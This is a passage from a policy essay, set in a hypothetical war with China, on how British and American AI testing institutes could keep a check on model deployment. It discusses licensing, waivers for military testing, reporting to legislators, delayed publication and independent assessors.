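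### Britain as a belligerent and as an ally that stays out

If Britain fought, its forces would probably use some American models, since the September partnership with the United States is meant to help the two militaries work together. Washington would then have a practical reason to let British experts see those models. But it might share the models with the Ministry of Defence and GCHQ, which already handle American secrets, and not with the institute. In that case, ministers could second the institute's staff to the ministry's laboratory during the war.

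The ministry's rules would let senior officials and ministers approve urgent uses of AI without asking the institute. The institute could help most with planning and intelligence tools built on language models. Its directors could still warn Prime Minister Burnham in a letter, as they did in November, but he would be unlikely to read it aloud to a parliamentary committee while British sailors were in danger. Most of the institute's research on loss of control would slow as its cyber experts moved to war work.

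If Britain stayed out of the war, there would be fewer orders and less secrecy. The institute would spend more of its time defending British networks, because Chinese hackers might attack Britain if it was sending America intelligence or supplies. Ministers could use the Civil Contingencies Act only if the war seriously threatened Britain, for example by disrupting its energy or communications. A chip shortage would probably not be enough.

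The institute would also be freer to publish an unwelcome finding about an American model, although ministers would worry about offending an ally at war. But it would be least likely to see new American models if Britain stayed out of the war. The White House kept new models from British testers in September 2026, when neither country was fighting China. British experts would still have models already on sale, Chinese models with public weights, and whatever DeepMind could legally show them. A British warning might therefore be about a model from the year before, but it could carry real weight in Washington because it would come from a friendly government with no part in the fighting.

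### Designs that would keep a brake in wartime

Congress could start by giving an agency the power to delay a model. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) finds that no American agency has the authority to license AI models, so Congress would have to create it. The paper recommends exempting the licensing agency from the usual White House review and public consultation on new rules, because AI moves faster than those procedures. It also recommends stating exactly when a company becomes entitled to a licence, so that courts do not strike the scheme down for unfairness.

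Clear rules would also help testers get honest cooperation, because companies may report fewer weaknesses if they lose products for reporting them. Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) criticizes the way the dispute over Anthropic's models ended, through private letters that left no public standard for the next dispute. Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a transparent process set out in law. The point is sound, though it was partly self-interested, since Anthropic had just lost two products through an opaque process.

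A licensing law for companies would still leave the armed forces free to use whatever they could get. To restrain them, Congress or Parliament would have to require a test before military use, and no legislature would do so without an exception for emergencies. The law's effect would then depend largely on how the exception was worded. An official who can waive a test by saying nothing will do so often. If the defense secretary had to sign each waiver, give a reason, and arrange for the test within 60 days of delivery, urgent deployments could go ahead and the secretary would be responsible for them.

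Someone outside the executive would need to read those waivers. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation kept some influence during the rush to buy armoured vehicles partly because the law required reports to Congress. The American centre could send classified findings to the committees that oversee the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. In Britain, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee already reads secret material, although its remit would probably have to grow to cover the institute. Legislators rarely overrule a government during a war, so reporting to them would work mainly by making officials expect questions. The centre and the institute would also need staff to write the reports, as Hegseth's cuts to the Director's office showed.

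Delayed publication is the easiest of these reforms to adopt. A rule could require the institutes to publish each finding after a fixed period, for example twelve months, unless a named official certified that publication was still dangerous. Frontier models go out of date quickly, so a year-old result on a retired model would rarely help an enemy. The exception would be a model still running inside a targeting system, which is also the case the public would most want to know about. A late report cannot stop a deployment that has already happened, but the prospect of publication can make a tester less willing to sign off on something embarrassing, and the report would give historians and the next government evidence of what the institutes found.

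The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department choose independent assessors from America's federally funded research centres, which are nonprofit or university bodies on long government contracts. The candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. They have cleared staff and secure buildings, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. Officials would still make the final decision. The criteria for becoming a trusted partner are currently unknown, and NIST would publish them.

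This would address the Federation's concern that the NSA is judging its own work when it decides which models are covered. It would help less with decisions about military use, because the Defense Department pays for much of these centres' work and would be choosing who assessed products it wanted to deploy. Although a centre has no stake in the success of a developer's launch, it has a reason to keep its sponsor happy. Congress could reduce this problem by paying for the assessments separately and requiring the centre to send each one to the oversight committees and the Pentagon at the same time. The assessments would also take extra time. A 30-day review has room for that, but a seven-day review probably doesn't, unless the assessors were already working beside the NSA's testers when the war began.
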